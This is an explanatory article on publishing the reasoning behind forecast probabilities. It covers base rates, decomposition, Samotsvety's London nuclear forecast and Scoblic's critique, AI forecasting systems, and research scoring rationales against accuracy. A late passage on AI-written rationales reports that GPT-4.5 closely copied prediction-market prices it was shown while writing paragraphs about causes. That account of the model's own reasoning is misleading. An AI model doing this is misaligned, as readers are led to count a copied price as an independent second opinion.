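# Written forecast rationales: publishing the reasoning behind a probability

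## What a written rationale adds to a probability

A written forecast rationale explains a forecaster's probability by giving the facts it rests on, what happened in similar cases, and the arguments for raising or lowering it. The practice developed around forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The organisers need only the probability to score a forecast, but someone who has to act on it, or who wonders why their own number differs, usually needs the rationale as well.

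A question from a 2019 tournament shows the difference. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, asked whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September that year. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues quote two of the answers in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un, when he feels overlooked, "goes to great lengths to get the attention of everyone in the room". Another noted that the country's last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

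The remark about Kim takes the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case, while the remark about 2017 takes the outside view, reasoning from how similar cases turned out. The outside view needs a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and yields a base rate, which is how often the event happened in that class. Between the start of 2018 and the opening of the question, a little over five periods as long as the one being forecast passed without a launch. That is too little data to justify a forecast of 0%, so a forecaster might add one imaginary launch and one imaginary quiet period (a standard correction for small samples), which gives one in seven, or about 14%.

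The base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. North Korea carried out 17 missile tests in 2017, so a count starting that year would give a much higher rate. The government announced a halt to its tests in April 2018, which is a reason to start later, but it resumed firing short-range missiles in May 2019, which casts doubt on that choice. A reader who sees only "14%" can't tell which of these facts the forecaster considered.

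North Korea fired a medium-range missile, the submarine-launched Pukguksong-3, on 2 October 2019, two days after the window closed, so the answer to the question was no. Tournaments commonly grade such forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On this question, a forecast of 14% would have scored about 0.02 and a forecast of 70% would have scored 0.49. If North Korea had fired the missile two days earlier, the same forecasts would have scored 0.74 and 0.09. One outcome is very little evidence of whose reasoning was better. Karvetski and colleagues expect the outside view to score better over many questions, but they grant that real insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison class.

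### Facts, reasons and models

FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting system, proposed in 2024 that a rationale has three components: facts, reasons and models. A longer answer to the North Korea question contains some of each. Its author cites the fact that North Korea ran several medium-range tests in 2017, and gives reasons on both sides. Trade disputes and Iran were distracting President Trump, so Pyongyang might feel forgotten, but too much attention could get it into trouble with China. The author also describes a rough model, a cycle in which sanctions lead to provocation, a demand for aid, aid, and then sanctions again.

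FutureSearch asks forecasters to list the facts their forecast depends on and link them to primary sources. It sets a much higher standard for reasons, the adversarial collaboration, in which two people who disagree write a joint account of the evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a contest for such collaborations in 2019, and by FutureSearch's count the two sides reached a shared conclusion in four of eight entries.

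A model, in this sense, has parts that a reader can change. The North Korean cycle barely qualifies, since nobody could get a probability out of it. By contrast, a forecaster might give a bill an 80% chance of getting out of committee, then a 50% chance of passing one chamber, then a 60% chance of passing the other, which multiply to 24%. Splitting a question up like this is called decomposition, and it lets a reader who knows the committee better than the forecaster replace the 80% and keep the other two numbers.

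### What a reader can do with a rationale

The most basic use of a written rationale is to let readers check the facts behind a probability. They can look up, for example, whether North Korea launched a medium-range missile in 2018. Readers outside Pyongyang can't check a claim about how Kim feels when other leaders ignore him, so they may reasonably give it less weight.

A rationale also lets readers update a forecast when news arrives. In the bill example, if the committee approves the bill, readers can raise the forecast from 24% to 30% without asking the forecaster. Real rationales rarely allow such an exact update. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Newport (2026), who directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, reported that the centre's forecasters put a 30% chance on the United States deploying more than 1,000 troops into Iran before the end of May. The 30% was an aggregate,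 one probability computed from many forecasters' probabilities, in this case their median. One reason was that Marine units trained to seize territory were on their way to the region. If those units had turned back, a reader would have known to lower the 30%, but not by how much.

When two forecasters disagree, their rationales can show what the disagreement is about. The same group put the chance of a recession in the US or the EU in 2026 at 35%, against a historical base rate of around 10 to 15%. The worried forecasters pointed to energy, and one warned that the risk would rise sharply if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for months. The calmer ones pointed to healthy consumer demand. How long the strait would stay closed looks like a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on the larger question.

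Agreement can also mislead, because matching probabilities don't show whether the forecasters used the same evidence. Suppose two advisers each put a 70% chance on a fugitive being in a certain house. If both read the same report, 70% is still about right. If they started from even odds and used entirely separate evidence, the combined probability is about 84%, because multiplying each adviser's odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9.

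Finally, a rationale gives readers a weak basis for judging a forecaster before the outcome is known. This matters most when the forecaster has no long record or the question won't resolve for decades. Karvetski and colleagues found that more accurate forecasters used comparison classes more often, but the correlations were modest, and a fluent writer can be wrong.

### How the practice arose, and who publishes

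IARPA's first large forecasting programme ran four yearly rounds between 2010 and 2015. Its best-known entrant was the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers. The researchers asked people working in teams to justify their forecasts to each other, but accuracy was mostly what counted, and many participants wrote little or nothing. In the first year Good Judgment assigned 2,400 people to its experiments. Karvetski and colleagues could use the writing of only 69, because they required at least ten predictions and rationales of at least ten words, and excluded people who traded in prediction markets. By the fourth year, 1,048 people met the same standard.

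The project also produced the term superforecaster, for a forecaster identified as a top performer in past tournaments. It picked 60 of them after the first year and had about 180 by the fourth. They wrote longer rationales than other participants, averaging 83 words in the last year, against 28 for untrained volunteers working alone. These rationales were working notes, mostly for teammates. Publishing rationales for outsiders to rely on came later, and three organisations now publish many of them, in different ways.

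Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters whose main founders, according to *Samotsvety Forecasting*, are Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. It became known by winning a tournament called CSET-Foretell with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the next team's. The group has published its forecasts on nuclear war and AI as essays that explain the reasoning. It has also published a post-mortem of a forecast in which one member put 81% on the US Supreme Court overturning a North Carolina court's ruling in *Moore v. Harper*, which the Court upheld. The author traced the error partly to a base rate that wasn't specific enough, rather than dismissing it as bad luck. That diagnosis is only possible when the original reasoning is on record. Samotsvety also takes consulting work and gives clients justifications that the public doesn't see, although a 2021 report on prediction markets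 for the lending company Upstart was later published. As of February 2026, the newest post on Samotsvety's site dated from October 2024, though its home page still invited consulting requests in July 2026.

The Swift Centre is a nonprofit that set out to publish expert forecasts and explain the reasons behind them, according to *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*. Its 2026 articles give a median for each question and quote unnamed forecasters. Some of the quotations are useful. For example, one forecaster listed what had to happen after the fighting stopped for shipping through Hormuz to return to normal: crews had to clear the mines, insurers and carriers had to agree to resume, and then traffic had to stay high for about a week, because the question used a seven-day average. But the articles don't give the probability that went with each quotation, so a reader can't tell whether the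 most persuasive forecaster was at 10% or 60%.

The Forecasting Research Institute is closer to an academic group. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project. The institute described the first generation of that research as a proof of concept, carried out under clean experimental conditions, that still had to be turned into something decision-makers could use. Its *About FRI* lists expert panels, new forecasting methods and forecasts of what would happen under different policies. It publishes its results in papers and newsletters and, unlike the other two, doesn't advertise a private service. Its largest body of rationales comes from a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of the participants' reasoning. The panel was still running in 2026, when the institute's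 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported its ninth wave.

### Is the reasoning worth more than the number?

FutureSearch argued in 2024 that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final probabilities, and that the field loses most of that value. Its main reason was that tournaments leave little time for each question. Organisers need many resolved questions to tell skill from luck, so a typical tournament has 30 or more. Spending ten hours on each would take 300 hours, which few entrants have. The winning strategy is to get every question into roughly the right range, avoid large mistakes and update quickly when something changes. Tournaments give almost no reward for deeper work, such as the half-day one of the company's founders described spending on a single Supreme Court case. The founder built historical models of how ideology, swing votes and lower-court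 rulings affect the justices, and was still finding improvements hour after hour.

Even more of the reasoning can be lost when forecasts are published. When the company Good Judgment polled 50 superforecasters on the origins of Covid-19, it reported that they had used base rates but not what the base rates were. FutureSearch also cited accuracy as a reason to want rationales. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score for AI questions was 0.182 at the time, compared with 0.11 for all questions. The closer a score is to 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, the less useful a probability is on its own and the more a reader would want the facts and models behind it.

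FutureSearch had an interest in this conclusion because the main attraction of the system it sells is its legible reasons. Its evidence was also largely anecdotal, and nobody had measured how much a rationale was worth to its reader. The claim about incentives seems right regardless of who makes it. The claim about relative worth is harder to accept in general, for reasons that a grantmaker who funds forecasting work gave in the discussion that followed. Rationales take time. When a forecaster has a good enough track record, the number is enough, as it is for most people who look at a weather forecast. Even without such a record, bare numbers show when opinion shifts and where people disagree, so everyone can see where a longer conversation would be useful.

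The grantmaker suggested that decision-makers may ask for rationales partly because they don't trust forecasts. If so, a rationale doesn't address the underlying distrust. With one written by AI, decision-makers might just go from suspecting that forecasters make up their numbers to suspecting that a language model made up the reasons.

FutureSearch conceded that distrust was undoubtedly part of it, but said that in its experience, senior people would glance at the chart of past accuracy, nod, and ask how to use the forecast. A campaign deciding where to spend its next advertising dollar needs a model of how voters behave, which the odds of winning don't provide. FutureSearch also cited Google DeepMind, which hired Swift Centre forecasters although it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and a large prediction market of its own. That is suggestive, though a company might hire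 forecasters for other reasons, such as wanting its own questions answered in private. When DeepMind published the results in a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities, it listed themes and a few points of disagreement but didn't include any forecaster's complete argument.

The objection about cost has weakened a lot since then. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It returned 7% after five minutes, for $8, with four groups of reasons and 212 cited sources. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning from three such systems online alongside forecasts by experts and by the Metaculus community. Rationales are now cheap to produce, but checking them takes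 more work, and few people who pay $8 for a forecast will open all 212 sources.

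## How to write and publish a rationale

Readers can judge a rationale without opening every source if its author sets out each step from the question to the probability. Forecasters work best in a fixed order, because someone who already has a number in mind can easily find a comparison class to match it.

### From the question to the number

The author first defines what would count as the event happening, including the deadline and the source that will settle it. When Scott Alexander asked a human superforecaster about the chance of halving colds, the forecaster gave a range of 5 to 10% because the question was ambiguous, Astral Codex Ten reported. The question could mean halving the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year.

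Forecasters also misread clear questions. Chris Adams, who works at the US research organisation RAND, misunderstood how a question about the Space Force's budget defined its measure, and noticed the mistake only after reading other people's rationales. Adams wrote the best rationale of the month in a recent RAND forecasting tournament, and a colleague, Joseph Matveyenko, had the best accuracy score over five months. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* is an interview with both about how they work.

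Both begin with a comparison class and a base rate. A mentor advised Matveyenko to use the base rate as the first forecast and adjust it later. To forecast whether Vladimir Putin would cease to be president, Adams reasoned as an actuary would, which presumably means starting from death rates for men of Putin's age. The rationale should give the class, the period and the count, because a reader can argue with "3 of 40 since 1990" more easily than with "historically rare". Matveyenko used averages of recent months until other forecasters objected that these weren't true base rates, and then began to spell out the steps.

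The next step is to adjust for the case at hand. To forecast wildfires, Adams worked out the usual trend for July, then raised it because the US weather agency expected a hot, dry summer. Adams also looked at earlier hot, dry Julys, which gives readers some evidence for the size of the adjustment as well as its direction. To avoid overreacting, Matveyenko moves only about a third of the way at first, so if news seems to justify a jump from 20% to 80%, Matveyenko raises the forecast to 40%.

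Decomposition helps when each part has its own evidence. Matveyenko approached a ranked-choice mayoral election by studying how votes had moved between candidates in past counts. If the author multiplies probabilities, each one must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Long chains are also worth rechecking, because six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, which is too low if the event could happen in a way the chain leaves out.

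The author then writes the strongest opposing case, in terms that someone who believed it would accept. Metaculus includes a weaker version of this step in the prompt for its own forecasting bots. Before giving a probability, a bot has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. This is weaker because a scenario only shows that an outcome is possible, while the opposing case should explain why a sensible person would find it likely.

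The author then names the news that would change the forecast, and preferably the new probability too. In an October 2022 update on the risk of nuclear war, Samotsvety told readers it would recommend leaving London if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which anyone could watch for without consulting the group again.

The last step is to check that the text supports the number. One way is to show a colleague the text without the number and ask what probability it implies. If the forecast is 10% and the colleague guesses 40%, the author either left out an important reason or has weaker grounds for confidence than they thought.

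The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers a ten-item checklist with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The last four items are mostly about politics. Most of the list fits somewhere in this procedure:

| Item | Where it comes in |
|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Base rate |
| Hunt for the right information | Base rate and adjustment |
| Adjust and update forecasts | Adjustment, and what would change the forecast |
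| Mathematical and statistical models | Base rate and decomposition |
| Post-mortem analysis | After the outcome, with the original text at hand |
| Select the right questions | Before any writing |
| Know the power players and their preferences | Adjustment |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | Adjustment |
| Other perspectives | Opposing case |
| Wildcards and accidents | Opposing case, and some probability left over for surprises |

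The checklist is designed to help forecasters reach a good probability, so it doesn't include checking the finished text against the number. It can also be used to describe forecasters. FutureSearch has used it to compare how prominent each item is for different AI models.

### Samotsvety's forecast of March 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) published a forecast for people who were wondering whether to leave big cities. Five members and three outside forecasters estimated the chance that a given person in London would die in a nuclear explosion in the month up to 10 April. They put it at 24 in a million (24 micromorts). For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours, and the group didn't recommend leaving.

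The forecast is a chain of four probabilities:

- a 0.067% chance of nuclear warfare between Russia and NATO within the month
- if that happens, an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon hits London
- if one does, a 25% chance that an informed person hasn't managed to leave beforehand
- for someone still there, a 78% chance of dying

The product 0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 is 0.0000235, or 23.5 micromorts, which matches the headline figure apart from rounding. Doubling any one of these factors doubles the result. Readers who are sure they would never leave can replace the 25% with 100% and get 94 micromorts, while those who would leave at the first sign of trouble might use 10% and get about 9.

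The period a forecast covers matters just as much. Someone who took the monthly figure of 24 micromorts for a yearly one would understate the year's risk twelvefold if the danger stayed constant, though the group expected it to fall. The October update is less clear about its period. Samotsvety recalled that in March it had put about 0.01% on a nuclear weapon hitting London in the next month, and now gave about 0.02% for "the next 1-3 months". The estimated monthly risk had doubled if that means one month, but fallen by a third if it means three.

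The least certain link is the chance of nuclear war, since Russia and NATO have never fought one. Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, published a simple model for it. Sempere took 1953 as the first year of Russian nuclear weapons, counted 69 years from then, and applied the same small-sample correction as in the North Korean example. That gives 1 in 71 per year, or about 0.12% per month, which Sempere halved because the method tends to overestimate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but starting there only lowers the result from 0.059% to 0.056%. Because Sempere published the calculation, a reader can find the mistake and see that it barely changes the result.

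A bigger dispute was about the comparison class. In the comments on Samotsvety's post, one reader argued that ordinary months are a poor guide to a month of crisis, just as the usual rate of cancelled flights is a poor guide to a flight during a winter storm. This reader would have started from the Cuban missile crisis and perhaps half a dozen similar episodes. The forecasters thought the situation was much milder than those, and closer to Russia's invasions of Georgia and Crimea.

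### Where Scoblic disagreed

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert at the think tank New America, reviewed each step of the forecast and estimated about 370 micromorts, about 16 times Samotsvety's result. The last column shows what Samotsvety's result would be if it replaced only that one number with Scoblic's.

| Link | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warfare within the month | 0.067% | 0.104% | 37 |
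| A weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 85 |
| Failing to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 66 |
| Dying if still there | 78% | 78% | 24 |

Scoblic's and Samotsvety's estimates of the chance of nuclear war were fairly close, but Scoblic found the group's reasoning thin. Samotsvety had said that an earlier estimate, 0.38% a year, was too high, partly because of "new de-escalation methods". It linked those words to a page about the Washington-Moscow hotline, which was set up in 1963. The group's own forecast came to 0.8% a year. Scoblic assumed that the group had started below 0.38% and raised its forecast because of the invasion, but the post didn't give the starting point. Scoblic broke the problem down differently, into a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance of such a war turning nuclear.

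The disagreement about leaving London was largely a misunderstanding. Scoblic had pictured people trying to leave after a nuclear war began. Samotsvety meant people who would leave earlier, once events crossed a line they had chosen in advance, and Scoblic agreed that their chances would be better. Putting the 25% back into Scoblic's chain lowers the result from 370 to 132 micromorts. Samotsvety replied that this brought Scoblic's estimate within the range of its own forecasters, although the highest forecast in its published range was 112.5.

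The group also pointed out that the earlier estimate of 0.38% was a simple average of several people's forecasts. The group preferred the geometric mean of odds, which gave 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that this method would lower the estimated chance of war a bit.

The remaining question, whether a nuclear war can stop once it has started, accounted for the largest gap in the chain. An 18% chance of a weapon hitting London means an 82% chance that the fighting stops first or goes elsewhere. Scoblic considered this far too confident on a question that strategists have argued over since the start of the Cold War, and noted that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers". Samotsvety answered that there were at least four possible outcomes (a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London), so even complete ignorance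 would justify only 25%. It went lower because both sides would want to avoid losing their capitals. Scoblic objected that anyone can make escalation look as unlikely as they like by splitting "containment" into more outcomes.

I think Scoblic is right about that: the 25% depends on the list, and nothing in the argument justifies that particular list.

Both sides still learned from the exchange that they agreed about how deadly a bomb would be, had misunderstood each other about evacuation, and mainly differed over escalation. They could not have learned this from the two totals, 24 and 370, alone.

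The outcome couldn't have settled the disagreement, since both forecasts made a nuclear strike on London very unlikely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Ukraine Post #8* that people who make any such forecast can look back and judge whether their reasoning was good, but that it is meaningless for them to say they were right.

### Publishing for a group

A group has to decide whether to publish each forecaster's rationale or one summary. Individual rationales show which arguments led to which probability, but they are long and repeat each other. A summary is easier to use but tends to leave out the less common approaches. For example, some of Samotsvety's forecasters began with the chance of a conventional war, as Scoblic thought they should, but the post didn't include their numbers. A sensible compromise is to publish a short summary and attach the individual rationales, each with its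 author's probability.

The spread of forecasts is worth showing because an aggregate can hide large disagreements. Samotsvety's aggregate of 24 micromorts left out the highest and lowest forecasts. With them included, the aggregate was 3.1 and the forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5. The aggregate fell so far because one forecast was close to zero, and a geometric mean is very sensitive to values near zero. The group disclosed this, but in a footnote.

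Uncertainty about the aggregate can also change the decision. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, guessed in the comments that the estimate had a 25% chance of being at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance of being a hundred times too low. Another reader worked out that the expected risk would then be 7.75 times the headline figure. Lifland decided those chances were too high and cut them to 10% and 0.5%, which still roughly doubled the estimate.

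Dissenters should write their own case where possible, since colleagues who disagree with an argument may not give its best version. Samotsvety linked to a separate write-up by Daniel Filan, whose estimate was about 100 micromorts, and included his numbers in the aggregate.

A rationale should start with the number if the reader has to act today, but with the reasons if the group wants the reader's independent opinion, because seeing a number tends to pull people's estimates towards it. Adams, at RAND, read other forecasters' views only after making a prediction. Samotsvety's October update gave the group's numbers but also included a template for readers to enter their own.

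Groups also make mistakes, and readers may act on a forecast before the group corrects it. The day after publishing that update, Samotsvety found an error in how it had combined the forecasts. It changed the estimates, explained why, and kept a link to the old post.

### Rationales written or summarised by AI

AI can make a large set of rationales easier to read. Adams particularly liked the AI summaries of what other forecasters in the RAND tournament had written. Any summary can omit or distort some of the reasoning, so AI summaries should link to the originals.

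AI systems also write rationales. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published the reasoning of three forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The group made the reasoning searchable, changed only its formatting, and kept resolved questions on the page. But Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus numbers on the same page are from 11 August, so a difference between them may come from eight weeks of news rather than from different reasoning.

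On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a newer comparison, reported that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain.

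AI systems may be less reliable on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, about a year before the November state of the field that *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes. Every step after the first in a chain like Samotsvety's is a conditional forecast, so an AI-written decomposition deserves more checking than the system's overall record might suggest.

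Such a check turns up two problems in FutureSearch's rationale about colds. The system attributed its 7% to a "conjunctive chain of requirements", citing more than 200 viruses that cause colds, a tight development schedule, people's reluctance to use a daily spray against a mild illness, and the lack of national data on colds. It gave no probability for any of these, so a reader who is more hopeful about vaccines can't work out a new total. Four requirements at about 51% each would multiply to 7%, but so would many other combinations. The lack of data also differs from the other reasons, because it affects whether anyone could confirm the result, not whether people catch fewer colds.

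Even a rationale without such gaps may not describe what produced the number. People often don't know what influenced their judgment. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Forecasters can also hold a view that their published model doesn't capture. Lifland's model of the London risk gives a range for each link. The geometric midpoints of those ranges (the square root of the lowest value times the highest) multiply to about 16 micromorts, while Lifland's median was 51. Lifland said the model was a quick one, but a reader who saw only the model would have inferred too low a forecast.

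With AI systems, the gap between the rationale and the actual source of the probability can come from how developers build them. Many systems combine the results of several models or several attempts, so no single chain of reasoning leads to the final probability. A system may also copy a market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that testers had shown it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the argument, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. A model that copies a price can still write several paragraphs about causes, and a reader who already knows the price would wrongly count them as a second opinion. Some systems do disclose their reliance on markets. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI forecaster wrote that it had "relied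 heavily on market-based trackers" to forecast a decision on US interest rates.

Readers can test an AI forecaster's rationale in a way that is hard to do with a person's. They can remove a fact presented as decisive, or hide the market price, and run the forecast again several times. If the probability hardly moves when the fact is removed, the fact probably wasn't decisive.

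## Judging a forecast by its rationale

A reader who wants to judge a person's forecast before the outcome is known has to rely on the written rationale, because nobody can rerun a human forecaster with one fact removed. Researchers have measured how well this works by scoring thousands of old rationales for a feature, such as length or the use of a comparison class, and checking whether forecasts with higher-scoring rationales were more accurate.

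They report the link as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the feature gives no indication of accuracy, and at 1 accuracy rises in exact step with it. The values in between are easier to understand as a bet that, of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the better-scoring text is more accurate. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the bet wins 56% of the time at r = .2, 67% at r = .5 and 75% at r = .7. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in accuracy that is associated with the feature, which is 4%, 25% and 49% for these three values.

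### Measuring accuracy against the crowd

Someone who picks only easy questions will get a good Brier score whatever their reasoning, so the main studies compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.2, the crowd's median is 0.4, and the event doesn't happen. The crowd's Brier score is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the forecaster's result is the difference, +0.12. If the event does happen, the crowd scores 0.36 and the forecaster 0.64, and the result is −0.28.

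Suppose 0.2 was exactly right. Over many such questions the forecaster would gain 0.04 on average, but on one question in five they would look much worse than the crowd, and reading the rationale could not have predicted which one. This is why correlations for single forecasts are low even when the measure is good. Correlations for forecasters are much higher because researchers average each person's results over ten or more questions, which cancels out much of the luck.

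### Earlier studies of wording

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, trained classifiers to tell the most accurate users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, from the least accurate, using only what they wrote. The classifiers were right about 70% of the time for the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was about 65% when each group was expanded to 1,000, which included nearly all of the 2,284 people in the data. This second test is closer to the task most readers face, since few forecasters are at the extremes.

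A single written justification gave some information about a person's forecasting skill. The best classifier used each person's first justification to pick 100 likely good forecasters, and 67 of them were in the better half. Picking people by their score on that same first forecast, which is known only after the outcome, found 62 from the better half.

The better forecasters wrote more, used more numbers, wrote more about the past and hedged more. They tended to use phrases like "it seems unlikely", while worse forecasters tended to use phrases like "there will be". But when Zong and colleagues compared earnings forecasts made by the same financial analyst, the less hedged ones were more accurate. They suggested that skilled people hedge more in general, but that each person is more often right when they feel sure. That would explain both results, though they could test it on only 19 analysts.

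In the study that supplied the North Korean examples, Karvetski and colleagues looked for two habits of reasoning, one of which was the use of comparison classes. They took two rationales from each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without, and trained a model to tell them apart by words such as "last", "average" and "between". Taking both from the same question kept the model from treating a topic word like "gold" as a sign of a comparison class. The model's output correlated at .52 with the grades one researcher gave to more than 300 other rationales, so it was a usable but rough detector.

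The other habit was dialectical complexity, a measure of how much a writer weighs opposing considerations against each other. An existing program estimates it on a scale from 1 to 7, using cues such as the word "however". The program separately scores elaborative complexity, which means giving multiple reasons for the same side. On an overall scale that combines the two, the rationale about North Korea's cycle of sanctions and aid scored 4. Another forecaster's rationale, that the country "has no fear" of testing missiles and would likely do it again, scored 1.5.

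Forecasters who used comparison classes and those whose rationales showed more dialectical complexity tended to be more accurate. Among 485 paid forecasters in the 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was .18 for comparison classes and .20 for dialectical complexity, compared with .12 for word count and .11 for elaborative complexity. Among 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project, it was .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity. The correlation for hedging was less consistent, at .17 in the first dataset and almost zero in the second.

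In the project's last year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. These self-reports correlated with accuracy at only .15, compared with .33 for the detector's results on their text. A comparison class written in the rationale is better evidence of accuracy than a forecaster's report of having considered one.

### Sixty markers and one score

Detectors of this kind count words, and someone can write "last year" without using a comparison class. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced these detectors with a language model. They described sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), in ordinary English. One marker applies when a forecaster oversimplifies a complex situation, and another when the forecaster considers the time left before the deadline. OpenAI's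 GPT-4o scored every rationale on every marker, giving 0 for no evidence of the pattern, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence.

The texts came from the Good Judgment Project. The researchers kept 55,463 of 424,764 entries, taking each forecaster's first rationale on a yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. Much of what they excluded was boilerplate, and "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared over 37,000 times. Half of the rationales they kept had 35 words or fewer, so the results may not apply to longer essays like Samotsvety's.

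A statistical procedure then dropped the markers that weren't useful, weighted the rest and added them up into one composite score. The researchers set the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, so they never scored a forecast using weights derived from it. The table compares the composite with other ways of predicting accuracy. Each pair of rows uses the same data.

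| Comparison | Predictor | r per forecast | r per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | Composite of markers | .19 | .51 |
| | Older text methods | .06 | .39 |
| From one season to the next | Composite of markers | .16 | .55 |
| | Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Rationales with human ratings | Composite of markers | .23 | .50 |
| | Human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| New questions from 2025 | Composite of markers | .16 | .46 |
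| | Human ratings | .19 | .33 |

The new composite clearly beat the older methods, which included the comparison-class detector, the program for dialectical complexity, and more than a hundred counts of word types. Even so, a correlation of .19 leaves more than 96% of the variation between single forecasts unexplained. Luck accounts for a lot of that, but nobody knows how much a better reader could still explain.

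Agreement between the text and the number was the marker with the largest positive weight, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. Extreme confidence, such as writing that an event "will" happen, had the largest negative weight for single forecasts. For forecasters, oversimplifying had the largest negative weight, followed by a mismatch between text and number and by reasoning only from the inside view. Paying attention to the time left counted strongly in a forecaster's favour.

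Strong language isn't always a bad sign, though. A separate marker for calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight. The researchers hadn't predicted whether the weight would be positive or negative, because such language can reflect justified confidence. On 20 December 2013, for instance, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, and pointed out that time was running out.

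More surprisingly, the marker for dialectical reasoning got no weight in either composite, although dialectical complexity had been one of the best signs in the earlier study. The procedure drops markers that add little to the others, so the zero weight may only mean that people who weigh both sides also avoid oversimplifying. Naming the conditions that would change the forecast got no weight either. Doing so is still useful to the reader, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is accurate.

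Part of the .51 correlation may not reflect good reasoning. Agreeing with a teammate had one of the largest positive weights, but only people in teams could do that, and teams were more accurate anyway. GPT-4o was also trained on text written after the tournament, so its training data may have included some of the answers. The test on new questions largely avoids both problems, because the questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended, and the forecasters wrote their rationales before talking to anyone. With the old weights, the correlations fell only slightly, to .16 and .46.

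### Better at finding weak forecasts

The composite score is much better at identifying weak forecasts than at identifying the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by this score, the lowest group did 0.13 worse than the crowd on average and the third-lowest only 0.04 worse. Accuracy barely improved in the higher groups, with a gain of 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three. A reader can reasonably distrust a forecast because its rationale is bad, but has little reason to prefer a forecast with an excellent rationale to one with a decent rationale.

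Forecasters' accuracy kept rising at higher composite scores, but their track record predicted accuracy better. Accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, compared with .55 for the composite. The average size of a forecaster's updates did about as well as the composite, at .57, and forecasters who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate. For a single forecast, the composite was a slightly better predictor than the forecaster's record (.16 compared with .13), but both figures are low.

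The researchers also tried to improve crowd forecasts by keeping only the best ten or twenty of the first thirty forecasts on each question. This helped when they ranked forecasters by past accuracy or by their average composite score across all their rationales. Ranking forecasts by the score of the single rationale helped little, especially when the researchers took the median of the forecasts, which already limits the influence of outliers. An organiser who publishes a median therefore gains little by dropping forecasts with poor rationales.

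### What human readers reward

During the project's fourth season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, using the CHAMPS KNOW checklist as the standard. For the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating had a correlation of .07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Its correlation with the square root of the word count was .62, although length had no useful link to the accuracy of these forecasts.

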